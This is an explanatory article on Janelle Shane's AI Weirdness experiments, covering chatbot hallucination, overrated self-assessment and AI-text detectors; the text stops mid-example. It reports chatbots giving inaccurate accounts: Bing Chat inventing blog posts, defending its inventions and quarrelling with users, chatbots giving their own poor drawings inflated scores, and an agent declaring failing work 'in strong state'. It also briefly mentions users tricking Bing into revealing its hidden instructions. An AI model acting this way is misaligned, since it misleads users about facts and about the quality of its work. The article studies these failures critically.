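# Janelle Shane's AI Weirdness since ChatGPT: false claims by chatbots, AI-text detectors and hype

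## Shane's blog, and the search chatbot that invented posts for it

Janelle Shane is an optics researcher. Since 2016 she has written AI Weirdness, a blog about the odd things that artificial intelligence produces. The interview in Scientific American's *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous* traces her interest to a list of computer-generated recipes that called for shredded bourbon and chopped water. She liked it enough to generate more on her own laptop. Her 2019 book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, which takes its title from a pickup line written by a neural network, explains to general readers how AI works and what they can expect of it.

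Most of the chatbots on her blog run on language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For example, the name DEEPSEEK may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that really followed more likely. Developers call the result a base model, and it can continue many kinds of text, such as a recipe or a quarrel. In the next stage, called post-training, they turn it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, by training it further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its replies.

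Chatbots sometimes make fluent, confident statements that have no basis in fact. The usual word for this is "hallucination", though some people use "confabulation". Kalai and colleagues note that it differs fundamentally from human hallucination.

Shane's early posts had little to do with this problem. The small networks on her laptop wrote misspelled, half-garbled text, and nobody would have followed an instruction to chop water. By 2022 she was using GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model that wrote whole paragraphs in good English. She had it answer questions as a squirrel to show that a program can describe an inner life without having one. She told the magazine that it was "almost a shame" that the newer programs were so coherent. Their coherence also made errors harder to see, and since late 2022 many of her posts have tested chatbots on things that she or any reader can check.

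### "Search or fabrication?"

Microsoft launched its new Bing in February 2023. Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing* (2023) describes a service that ran on GPT-4 and other technologies, summarised web search results and let users chat. In *Bing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) writes that Dmitri Brereton checked the launch demonstration's comparison of two clothing companies, Gap and Lululemon, and found that many of the figures were made up.

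Shane asked Bing Chat about her own blog, where she knew the answers and could check its claims more easily than claims about a company's accounts. Her post on the results, "Search or fabrication?", dates from early 2023. It appeared on AI Weirdness after that year's Valentine's Day post and before her test of text drawings by a March version of ChatGPT.

Shane began by asking Bing Chat for examples of AI Weirdness posts. It named three projects, on paint colours, recipes and pickup lines, with two samples from each. Two of the six samples were invented: a bright orange paint called "Literally Grab" and a pickup line about a camera. She asked for more paint colours and got ten. Four (Flamingo Dream, Dull Lavender, Cummy White and Sore Af Green) had never appeared on the blog. The other six, including Grass Bat and Stoner Blue, were real names, but Bing Chat gave the wrong colour for five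 of them.

When Shane objected to Dull Lavender, the chatbot replied with an apology and attributed the name to a different experiment, in which a neural network had used HSV, a way of encoding colours by hue, saturation and value. Shane had run an experiment with HSV, but none of the colours in the reply came from it.

Her most recent post at the time collected methods that small language models had generated for persuading a large one. Bing Chat summarized the gist correctly and listed flattery, bribery, threats, logic and emotion, each with a sample sentence, but none of the samples were in the post. When she pointed this out, Bing Chat ended the conversation.

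The longest chain of inventions began when Bing Chat mentioned a nonexistent AI Weirdness post about the television series Battlestar Galactica. When Shane asked whether it had made the post up, it said no and claimed that the post was in her newsletter, "which is different from her blog". (Her newsletter is the blog, sent by email.) She asked for an excerpt, and Bing Chat produced four paragraphs of plot, with a numbered reference that linked to a real post of hers. That post was about Galactica, a language model from Meta that tended to make up scientific facts, and Bing Chat presumably linked to it because of the name. Asked to summarise the real post, Bing Chat again got the gist right but made up the examples, including a planet of cheese. When Shane asked how she had got Galactica to write about the planet, Bing Chat made up a leading question that she had supposedly asked and named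 the planet Cheesia.

Shane says she did not pick out the worst cases, and she thinks every reply contained invented facts. But she does not say how many questions she asked, and a result of four paint names out of ten does not show how often Bing Chat went wrong in general. A small blog is also a hard subject because few other pages repeat its content. Other users saw the same pattern on better-known subjects. A journalist at Mother Jones asked about Chinese fighter jets and received a quotation attributed to Geoff Morrell, a former Pentagon spokesman, with a link to an article in which Morrell does not appear. Bing Chat turned strident there too when the journalist raised the matter.

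### Shane's explanation, and Microsoft's

Shane writes that Bing Chat "is not a search engine; it's only playing the role of one". Its model has learned to continue text from the internet. The product gives it what is in effect the transcript of a conversation between a user and a search assistant, and the model fills in the assistant's lines. If the user asks for paint colours, the transcript is likely to continue with a list of them, and a list with some false names is about as probable as one with none, as long as the names sound plausible.

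The same reasoning explains what happened when Shane objected. Once a user disputes a fact, the transcript starts to look like an argument, and the model has learned from a great many internet arguments. In those, people who are called out for a wrong fact usually defend their position with more data. More data was therefore the likeliest next line, which is why the chatbot brought up the HSV experiment and the separate newsletter.

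Willison reproduces an exchange that illustrates this. In February 2023, a user wanted to see the second Avatar film, and Bing Chat replied that the film was not out yet because the year was 2022. Over several rounds, Bing Chat suggested that the user's phone had a virus or the wrong settings, and finally demanded an apology.

Willison also prints a set of instructions that users tricked Bing Chat into revealing. Microsoft had apparently placed them ahead of every conversation. They barred the model from adding information of its own where search results fell short, but it did so when answering Shane's questions. If the document is genuine (several people obtained much the same text by different methods), it supports her account, because instructions of this kind describe a role for the model to play but do not check what it says.

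ChatGPT had been public since November and had not produced nearly the same range of hostile replies. OpenAI had trained it on human ratings, and Willison guessed that Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead. On that view, the search chatbot learned to quarrel from old internet arguments, and users saw the quarrelling because Microsoft had done little post-training to prevent it. Shane's post does not separate these two causes, and her explanation remains an inference from the chatbot's output.

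Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin, whom Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat AI v96 Live* (2023) identifies as the CEO of Bing, described the mechanism in much the same terms but drew a different conclusion. In a remark recorded in Willison's *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023), he wrote that Bing tries to produce the most probable continuation, and that hallucination is the same thing as creativity. Engineers can clamp down on it, he wrote, but the result is "super-boring" because the chatbot keeps answering "I don't know" or only reads out search results, which are sometimes wrong as well. In the version Willison quotes, Parakhin conceded that the chatbot "shouldn't sound so confident in those situations".

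Within days Microsoft let users control this trade-off by choosing between creative, balanced and precise replies, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported on 2 March. Parakhin's defence is weak in Shane's case, because someone who asks which posts are on a blog doesn't need creativity, and "I don't know" would have been a good answer about Dull Lavender. The defence is stronger when a chatbot is probably right but not certain. The question then is how sure it should be before it answers.

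### Do models learn only to sound correct?

In a later post, Shane wrote that developers train language models to give answers that "merely sound correct". Kalai and colleagues, three of the four at OpenAI, offer the fullest theory to compare with hers. They attribute false answers partly to each of the two stages of training.

For the first stage they prove that a base model will make errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. They start from an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Take a pile that is half true statements and half plausible errors, and call a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model's probabilities sort the pile badly, the model must also be writing false statements. In symbols:

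err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text at the chosen cut-off, and ordinary training keeps it small. For a fact that nobody could work out, the model sorts wrongly about half the time, so the bound on the error rate is near 100%.

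Their standard example is birthdays, because no rule connects a person to a date. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Paint names from a neural network are just as arbitrary. The names alone don't show that "Grass Bat" is real and "Dull Lavender" is false.

This half of the theory is close to Shane's view. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* builds on earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026), another follow-up to that work, points out that the earlier framework has no notion of truth in the ordinary sense. A "fact" in it is whatever belongs to the source texts. But Kalai and colleagues reject one popular version of the argument, that models make false claims because they write one word after another. They note that human speakers do that too, and their proof covers any model that fits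 its output to the distribution of language.

They also hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up the answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They attribute the hallucinations that remain after post-training to the way tests are scored. Developers compare models on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

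Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns an average of p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Bing Chat's ten further paint names, six real and four not, can serve as an example. Under the usual scoring, the list earns 6 points, while ten replies of "I don't know" earn none. With t at 0.5, each error loses 1 point and the list still scores 2. With t at 0.75, the deduction is 3 points per error (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3), so the list scores 6 − 12 = −6, less than the zero for answering "I don't know" every time.

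Shane's phrase therefore needs a correction. Tests of this kind give points for correct answers and none for answers that only sound right, but they don't deduct points for wrong answers. This diagnosis is less gloomy than hers, since people can change a scoring rule. It is also convenient for a company whose models hallucinate, because it spreads the blame over the whole field. Kalai and colleagues say only that training towards such benchmarks "may" foster hallucination.

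The remedy works only if a model has some measure of its own uncertainty, and there is evidence that models do. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies, including one from 2022 by Saurav Kadavath and others, as evidence that a model's internal activity contains signals that predict whether its answer is accurate. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before post-training with reinforcement learning, the model was well calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gave a 70% probability were right. It was less well calibrated afterwards. Multiple choice is a far simpler setting than a chat about a blog, and nobody measured what went on inside Bing Chat when it produced Dull Lavender. Still, the findings suggest that a model does not treat its guesses and its well-founded answers alike. The reply may not reflect that difference,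 however. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

### How often models guess in 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis now measures this habit directly. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis (2025) justified the test with an argument close to that of Kalai and colleagues, that scoring without a penalty for errors gives laboratories a reason to have their models attempt every question. The "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, not the share of all its answers that are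 wrong.

By this measure OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. In late October Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and the same company's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. Working back from the firm's published scores gives roughly these results per 100 questions:

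| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

These results show Parakhin's trade-off. Argon almost never makes things up, but it leaves half the questions without a full answer. Opus gets 17 more right than Argon and 15 more wrong. Artificial Analysis subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to setting t at 0.5, and this puts Opus ahead of Argon by 48 to 46. With t at 0.75, Argon would lead by about 42 to 13. Carbon does well by either measure, so a model can guess rarely and still answer often.

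The low rates are recent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the first version of the test, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model still led the field in November 2025, when only four of 40 models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis has since replaced some of the questions, so the old and new rates are not strictly comparable, but the new questions are unlikely to explain a fall as large as 88% to 4%.

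Scoring has moved slightly in the direction Kalai and colleagues want. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 5% of the weight in its main index to not hallucinating, and 10% to accuracy on the same test. Companies' own figures can differ greatly from Artificial Analysis's. In September OpenAI reported a 4.2% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% within hours, as Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies of the announcement. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 50% for the same model, so it and OpenAI are almost certainly measuring different things.

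AA-Omniscience tests recall, but a chatbot with live search can also look things up. Search helps with recent events and obscure facts. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft explains why do LLMs hallucinate and make up answers* (2024) reported that in January 2024 Parakhin acknowledged that Bing's model might make things up with search switched off. With search switched on, a reader at least gets a link to open. But Bing Chat was running searches when it invented Shane's newsletter. The extracted instructions allowed it to link only to pages from its search results, which would explain why the imaginary excerpt came with a real link.

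A chatbot can also cite a page that supports its claim but is wrong. In March 2023, Willison (2023) described how Bing's chatbot answered that Google had shut down Bard, Bing's rival. It cited a news article about a tweet in which Bard had given the same answer, based on a joke in an online forum. These failures date from Bing's first weeks, and the 2026 rates for recall don't show how often a current chatbot misreports a page it has just retrieved.

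## Chatbots that praised their own drawings

In spring 2023 Shane began asking chatbots for ASCII art, which is a picture or large lettering made of keyboard characters such as slashes and underscores. She also asked them how good it was. A bad drawing is easier to spot than Bing Chat's invention of the colour Dull Lavender, which a reader could recognise only by knowing Shane's blog.

### Nothing below seven out of ten

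Her first post on the subject, "ASCII art by chatbot", covers ChatGPT (the version of 14 March 2023), Bing Chat and Google's Bard. Her requests on AI Weirdness were mostly for "amazing" or "incredible" ASCII art of some subject, plus a rating. These are some of the results, with Shane's descriptions of what she saw:

| Chatbot | Request | What it drew | Its rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Running unicorn | An elongated chickpea | 9/10 |
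| Bing Chat | Running unicorn | A cross between a rabbit and a bishop | 7/10 |
| Bard | Running unicorn | A pill-shaped heap | 10/10 |
| ChatGPT | Shark | A triangle with one circle near the top | 8/10 |
| Bard | Giraffe | A long caterpillar in a tiny tall hat | 9/10 |

The chatbots gave reasons for their scores. Bard found its unicorn "majestic and magical", and ChatGPT praised the "menacing presence" of its shark. When Shane asked for a longer horn on another unicorn, ChatGPT put the same figure on a tall, thin tripod and raised its score from 8 to 9. When she asked for clearer fingers on a long jumper, it added one diagonal line to an unrecognisable drawing and raised the score from 9 to 9.5. Shane never saw a rating below 7. Every change she suggested raised the score, unless the drawing already had a 10, which then dropped to 9.5.

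She concluded that the ratings follow "the way ratings should sound" and that the chatbots cannot judge the art. She had given the same explanation for Bing Chat's invented posts.

The scores alone are weak evidence for it. Shane picked examples that amused her and does not say how many drawings she asked for. Asking for "amazing" art also invites a reply that treats the art as amazing. She didn't ask the chatbots to rate anyone else's drawings, so they may have favoured their own work or may give everything at least a 7.

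*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a paper about models that grade medical answers, includes a measure that would separate these two possibilities. The measure is the average rank that outside judges give an answer among its competitors, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If outside judges ranked ChatGPT's unicorn fourth on average and ChatGPT ranked it second, the bias would be 4 − 2 = 2 places. Because everyone ranks the same drawing, its quality cancels out, so the measure can be fair even to a model that draws badly.

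### The same letters in a new chat

People can disagree about how good a drawing of a unicorn is, so for her next post on AI Weirdness, "What does this say?", Shane asked ChatGPT to draw words. Its attempt at "lies" clearly read "SIP". ChatGPT rated the lettering as fairly accurate, and when Shane asked whether it actually read "SIP", ChatGPT replied that it read "lies".

Shane then opened a new chat, pasted in the same art and asked what it said, telling ChatGPT that someone had sent it to her. ChatGPT now read it as "HELLO". When she gave it to Bard, Bard read "Google" and explained how the shapes formed each letter.

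This is the best experimental design in the four posts because it changes the conversation and keeps the picture the same. If ChatGPT had an odd but consistent way of reading these characters as "lies", it would have read "lies" in the new chat too. It didn't, so the first answer must have come from the conversation, where Shane's request already contained the word "lies". Without that word, ChatGPT defaulted to a common answer.

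However, she ran each version only once, and her questions were worded slightly differently. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so two chats can differ by chance. But a repeat in AI Weirdness' *Hidden 3D Pictures* in April 2024 had the same outcome. ChatGPT drew "BLUFF" as "BLLk" and read it back as "BLUFF", but in a new chat it read the same art as "ERROR".

Bing's chat window stripped the line breaks from any art that Shane pasted in, leaving an unreadable jumble of underscores and slashes. Bing Chat read it as "BING". Bard, asked to write the word "accuracy", drew something like a mangled cow, gave it 8/10 and praised the letters A and C. It also drew a cow for the phrase "Large language models are repositories of knowledge". Shane suspects that Cowsay influenced these drawings. Cowsay is a Linux command that prints similar cows, and its output may be common in the training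 text.

### Why text models misread ASCII art

The blogger Bhagpuss (2023), who had read both posts by 20 April, found it odd in *A Hopeless Enterprise* that the chatbots couldn't find an ASCII giraffe, since the web is full of ASCII art and Google finds one easily. The difference is that a search engine retrieves a stored picture, while a language model writes a new one token by token.

A chatbot reads and writes ASCII art as one long line of tokens, while people see a flat picture. In a drawing 30 characters wide, the character directly below another comes 31 places later, counting the line break. Tokens make this harder to work out, because several spaces or underscores in a row may be a single token, so the distance in tokens changes from row to row. A person sees a vertical stroke in a letter at once, but the model has to reconstruct it by counting.

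Models can learn some of this. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. It adds up token lengths to keep a running count of characters, compares the count with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word will fit. By the third line, it breaks in the right place with high probability. But fixed-width text is very common in training data and needs only a single running count, while reading block letters requires lining up marks across several rows at once.

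It also helps to have some idea of what the marks depict, and there is some evidence that models do. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) describe preliminary work on this, also at Anthropic, in *Circuits Updates*. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, they report that the same internal feature of a model responds to eyes in an ASCII face, in drawing code and in prose. Shane's view that the models have only patterns of wording to go on is therefore probably too strong, at least for models of 2025.

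If the layout is the main obstacle, models should do better when they see the art as an image, and they generally do. *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (2024) reports that models working from text alone failed on every ASCII word they had to recognize by shape because the drawing didn't contain the word's own letters. They did far better when they could turn the text into an image and view it. In *ASCIIBench* (2025), Luo, Fu and colleagues gave models a piece of ASCII art and four possible labels. GPT-5-mini chose correctly 61% of the time from text and 77% from an image, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 60% to 76%. GPT-4o gained only about two points. GPT-3.5, from the family behind the original ChatGPT, scored 40% from text, compared with 25% for random guessing.

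ASCII art is much harder for models to read when they have no labels to choose from. In *Unlocking the Latent Canvas* (2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues asked models to name what a piece of ASCII art shows and, separately, to draw things from new descriptions. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, graded the drawings, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.85).

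| Model | Drawing, score from 0 to 1 | Reading, share named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.51 | 30.5% |

The two models that drew best could rarely tell what someone else's drawing showed, so drawing well doesn't show that a model can check its work by reading it back. The two skills are related, though. When Zheng and colleagues trained a small model both to draw and to read drawings, it read them about 43% better, in relative terms, than one trained only to read them.

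### Code that ran and pictures that ChatGPT never saw

For her third post, "Chatbot, draw!", Shane had chatbots draw pictures in SVG, a text format in which code describes shapes for a browser to display. Chatbots are trained on a great deal of code, and she found that most of what they wrote ran without errors. ChatGPT described one piece of code as a pink pony with a blue mane and tail, a horn, a pair of wings and a star on its flank, but the browser drew a pink circle on a pink background, with staring eyes, huge lips and four chins. For the "tears of joy" emoji, ChatGPT explained which lines of code made the yellow face, but the picture showed two pink circles with a red diamond between them. Bard labelled the parts of a horse and put the labels in roughly the right places, but the circles and semicircles it drew looked nothing like a horse.

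Code runs if its grammar is correct, and a model can learn grammar from examples. But the shapes look like a pony only if their coordinates are right. Only the browser turned those coordinates into a picture, and ChatGPT didn't see it. ChatGPT could base its description on the request and the code, which were both about a pony.

The fourth post, *Hidden 3D Pictures*, is about a chatbot that doesn't write the code. Shane asked ChatGPT for Magic Eye pictures, the 1990s posters in which a 3D shape appears when viewers unfocus their eyes. The posters repeat a pattern across the page with small, calculated differences in spacing. ChatGPT returned a dolphin in psychedelic colours, plainly visible in the middle of the image, and told her to relax her vision until she could see it.

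At the time, ChatGPT passed such requests to DALL-E 3, a separate model that generates images from written descriptions. According to AI Weirdness, ChatGPT first wrote a paragraph describing the picture, DALL-E 3 made an image from it, and ChatGPT then added a caption without checking the image. The caption therefore described the requested picture. ChatGPT's description was also confused. For a unicorn, it called for a hidden image and also for a horn and mane "clearly discernable amidst the pattern".

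Google's Gemini, the successor to Bard, did the same with a dove. Gemini did have a model that could describe images, so Shane asked it to describe what it had just made. It declined, saying that a description would give away the solution to the puzzle. When she uploaded one of the doves to a new chat, Gemini described an ordinary dove and suggested which species it might be.

The fresh-chat test had a different result with Gemini. ChatGPT got the "SIP" and "BLLk" art wrong in both chats because it couldn't read it. Gemini could recognize the dove once somebody uploaded it. Shane's theory is that Gemini used its image recognition only on uploads and otherwise just generated text.

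She compared such products to "a phone full of apps". The text app can launch the image app, but they are separate programs, and adding another app doesn't make the text model smarter. This described ChatGPT well in 2024 but is now partly outdated. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into GPT-4o itself, so that one model handles the conversation and the picture and can use what it knows for both. In April 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, which can double-check its output, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that only paying users got this check at launch. Some of the old structure remains, since OpenAI's safety documentation for Images 2.0 still refers to requests sent to an image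 generation model.

### Pelicans on bicycles

Chatbots have become much better at drawing in code since Shane's ponies. In the best-known informal test, *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) asks each new model for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. He chose the subject partly because he likes pelicans and partly because he doubted that the training data contained one. By October 2024 he had tried 16 models, and one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew the bicycle as two circles joined by a triangle.

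Two years later, Willison (2026) calls the pelicans from Google's Gemini 4 Argon "all excellent". The one he shows has an accurate bicycle frame, feet touching the pedals on either side, and a fish in the basket. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also produced a good bird in November, though it had odd little fingers on the handlebars and a slightly misaligned pouch. At its highest effort setting, the same model used 128,000 tokens and ran out before it had drawn anything.

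Part of the gain may be specific to this kind of task. Willison knows that Google's staff have worked specifically on SVG, and labs now mention his pelicans in their publicity. He also found signs in one model's written reasoning that it recognised the benchmark, so he also had it draw an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars. Even if labs have trained their models to draw pelicans, no model of 2023 came close to these drawings.

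Current models can also look at their drawings, which ChatGPT could not do in Shane's tests. In Glaser's *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle* (November 2025), models drew the pelican, converted the code to an image, inspected it and kept revising until they rated the result satisfactory. Claude Opus 4.1 added a chain between the pedals and the rear wheel and improved the bird's proportions. Most of the others added details but kept the same basic composition, even where it was poor. GPT-5-Codex began with what Glaser calls a "layer cake of pelican parts" and added more layers. In a follow-up, Glaser named Gemini 3 Pro the clear winner at this task. Its log of versions lists incorrect motion lines in the sixth drawing, whereas none of the chatbots Shane tested had found a fault in its own drawing unprompted, apart from a lack of shading or detail. Seeing their drawings was still not enough for most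 of the models, and Glaser concluded that judging a drawing is a different skill from making one.

### Do models know how well they did?

Studies with larger samples support that distinction. Trent Cash and colleagues had people and four chatbots identify 20 hand-drawn sketches in a game like Pictionary. The players estimated their scores before and after the game. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 sketches, but it identified fewer than one on average. Afterwards it estimated its score at 14.4, according to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, published by Carnegie Mellon University in July 2025. The people were overconfident too, but they lowered their estimates after playing. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as people did, so not all the chatbots were bad at recognizing drawings. The researchers collected their data over two years, and some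 of the models were already old when the study appeared.

Models also overrate their own code. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished solution, without running any tests, and estimated the chance it was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

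The estimates were also a poor guide to which solutions had succeeded. In a random pair of one successful and one failed solution, the successful one had the higher estimate about 58% of the time for GPT-5.2-Codex, 55% for Opus and 51% for Gemini, compared with 50% by chance. The internal signals that help models know whether they can answer a factual question seem to be of little use here.

These results complicate Shane's explanation that ChatGPT read "SIP" as "lies" because the conversation had already established what the art said. Much like Shane's new chat, Kaddour and colleagues' reviewing agent had not produced the work or made earlier claims about it, yet it still overrated it. The researchers suspect that seeing a plausible solution is itself misleading. In one case, an agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk. The reviewing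 agent, which saw the finished code, estimated 82%, and the code failed. An agent can also overrate its work partway through a long project. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes one that, without first running a basic check, declared its system to be "in strong state" when it was scoring about 17, against 3,395 for the method it was supposed to beat.

A chatbot may also favour its own work, and some models do. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the bias is stronger when a judge recognises an output as its own. But favouritism doesn't explain the overconfidence in programming. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than those of other companies' models, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own, and both were overconfident about all the models' solutions.

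The wording of the request matters, as it may have when Shane asked for "amazing" art. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates dropped by about the same amount for working and failed solutions, so the reviewer became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. With Opus, they dropped by 16 points for failed solutions and 8 for working ones, and with Gemini by 18 and 5. That looks like better judgement, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure. All three models are several releases old by December 2026, and their successors may judge their own work better.

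## Detectors that took her book for machine writing

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a passage. In December 2022, Shane tried one on a book she had written herself. She described the result on AI Weirdness in a post called "Apparently I am a robot".

### The sandwich passage

OpenAI had released the detector in November 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, an early forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It scores how "fake" a passage looks. In Shane's excerpt, a magic hole in the ground produces random sandwiches, and she proposes training a neural network to find the few good ones. The first 36 tokens scored 92.99% fake. According to the tool's instructions, results become accurate only after about 50 tokens, so she added two more sentences. The score fell to 47.94% at 59 tokens but rose to 98.72% at 268. It was still about 92% at 510 tokens, the longest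 input the tool accepts.

The detector had labelled human writing as machine-written, an error researchers call a false positive. Other excerpts from the book passed. Until then the detector had mostly been right about texts whose origin Shane knew, even those from programs other than GPT-2, and she had suggested using it to catch cheats. She now withdrew that advice and called the tool "useless for detecting AI-generated text".

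In March 2019, Shane had found the opposite error in another detector, with machine writing passing as human. GLTR, made by researchers at Harvard and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, colours each word by how easily GPT-2 could have predicted it. It worked on GPT-2's own writing, as AI Weirdness (2019) reported. But a review of an Avengers film, written by a model trained on Amazon reviews, passed as human. Garbled biographies of Dungeons & Dragons characters from one of Shane's small networks also passed, even when she set the network to write as predictably as it could.

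Shane returned to the sandwich passage on 30 June 2023 in "Don't use AI detectors for anything important". A new study had tested seven detectors, and she tried one that had supposedly made no false positives on native speakers' essays. It gave her passage "a moderate likelihood of being written by AI" and picked the sentence about jam and old socks as the most human. She then used a prompt from the study to have ChatGPT reword the passage in "literary language". The old socks became "forsaken hosiery", and the detector rated the result as probably all human. It gave the same rating to ChatGPT's versions in Dr Seuss verse, in Old English and as a startup pitch.

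Shane concluded from this on AI Weirdness that a student who knows about detectors and has AI write or reword an essay is less likely to be flagged than one who never uses AI. Pastis (2023) reports in *Don't use AI detectors for anything important* that many people replied to her on Tumblr that detectors had flagged their papers even though they hadn't cheated.

### Perplexity and non-native writers

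Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported the study in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). In March 2023 they ran seven detectors, including the one for GPT-2, on two sets of human essays. One set was 91 essays from a Chinese website, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and the other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

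Liang and colleagues explain the gap by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token number i after reading the tokens before it. Suppose the four tokens of a phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens each time. If a rare word with a probability of 0.001 replaces the last token, the perplexity rises to about 11.

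Plain prose has low perplexity because it puts common words in a familiar order, which is what a model predicts. Chatbots also tend to choose probable words, so a detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of machine writing will also flag people who write simply. People writing in a second language often have fewer words to choose from. The 18 TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

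The TOEFL essays and the American eighth-graders' essays differ in more than the writers' first language, since one set was written for an exam and the other for school. A second experiment is better evidence. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a native speaker's vocabulary, the share flagged as machine-written fell from 61% to 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. ChatGPT had reworded both sets, so a detector that recognised machine writing should have flagged more of each, but these detectors were responding largely to vocabulary.

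Perplexity doesn't directly explain Shane's first result, because the GPT-2 detector is a trained classifier with no perplexity threshold. OpenAI made it by training an existing language model, RoBERTa, on examples to tell GPT-2's output from human text. *Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of false positives in non-native academic writing, lists it separately from detectors that compute token statistics. A classifier may learn to use predictability, but it may also learn other features of its training texts. According to the AI Weirdness archive, the word "fart" written 251 times scored 99.98% fake. That text is extremely predictable, but GPT-2 also tended to get stuck repeating itself, so the score doesn't show whether the detector was responding to predictability or repetition.

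The study supports Shane's conclusion about cheats for one group of students, TOEFL writers. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college application essays, and some detectors caught all of them. After ChatGPT reworded the essays in literary language, no detector caught more than 13%. An honest TOEFL writer had a 61% chance of being flagged, much higher than a cheat who had an essay reworded this way. An American eighth-grader had a 5% chance, probably about the same as the cheat's.

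### How many of the flagged students are innocent?

One passage can show that a detector makes false positives, but not how often. How far to trust a flag depends on that rate and also on how many of the essays are machine-written.

Take 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, and a detector that catches 90 of those. If it has a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 45 of the 900 honest essays, so a third of the 135 flagged students are innocent. At 0.5% it flags four or five honest essays, about one in 21 of all those flagged. If AI wrote only 30 of the essays, the results are worse:

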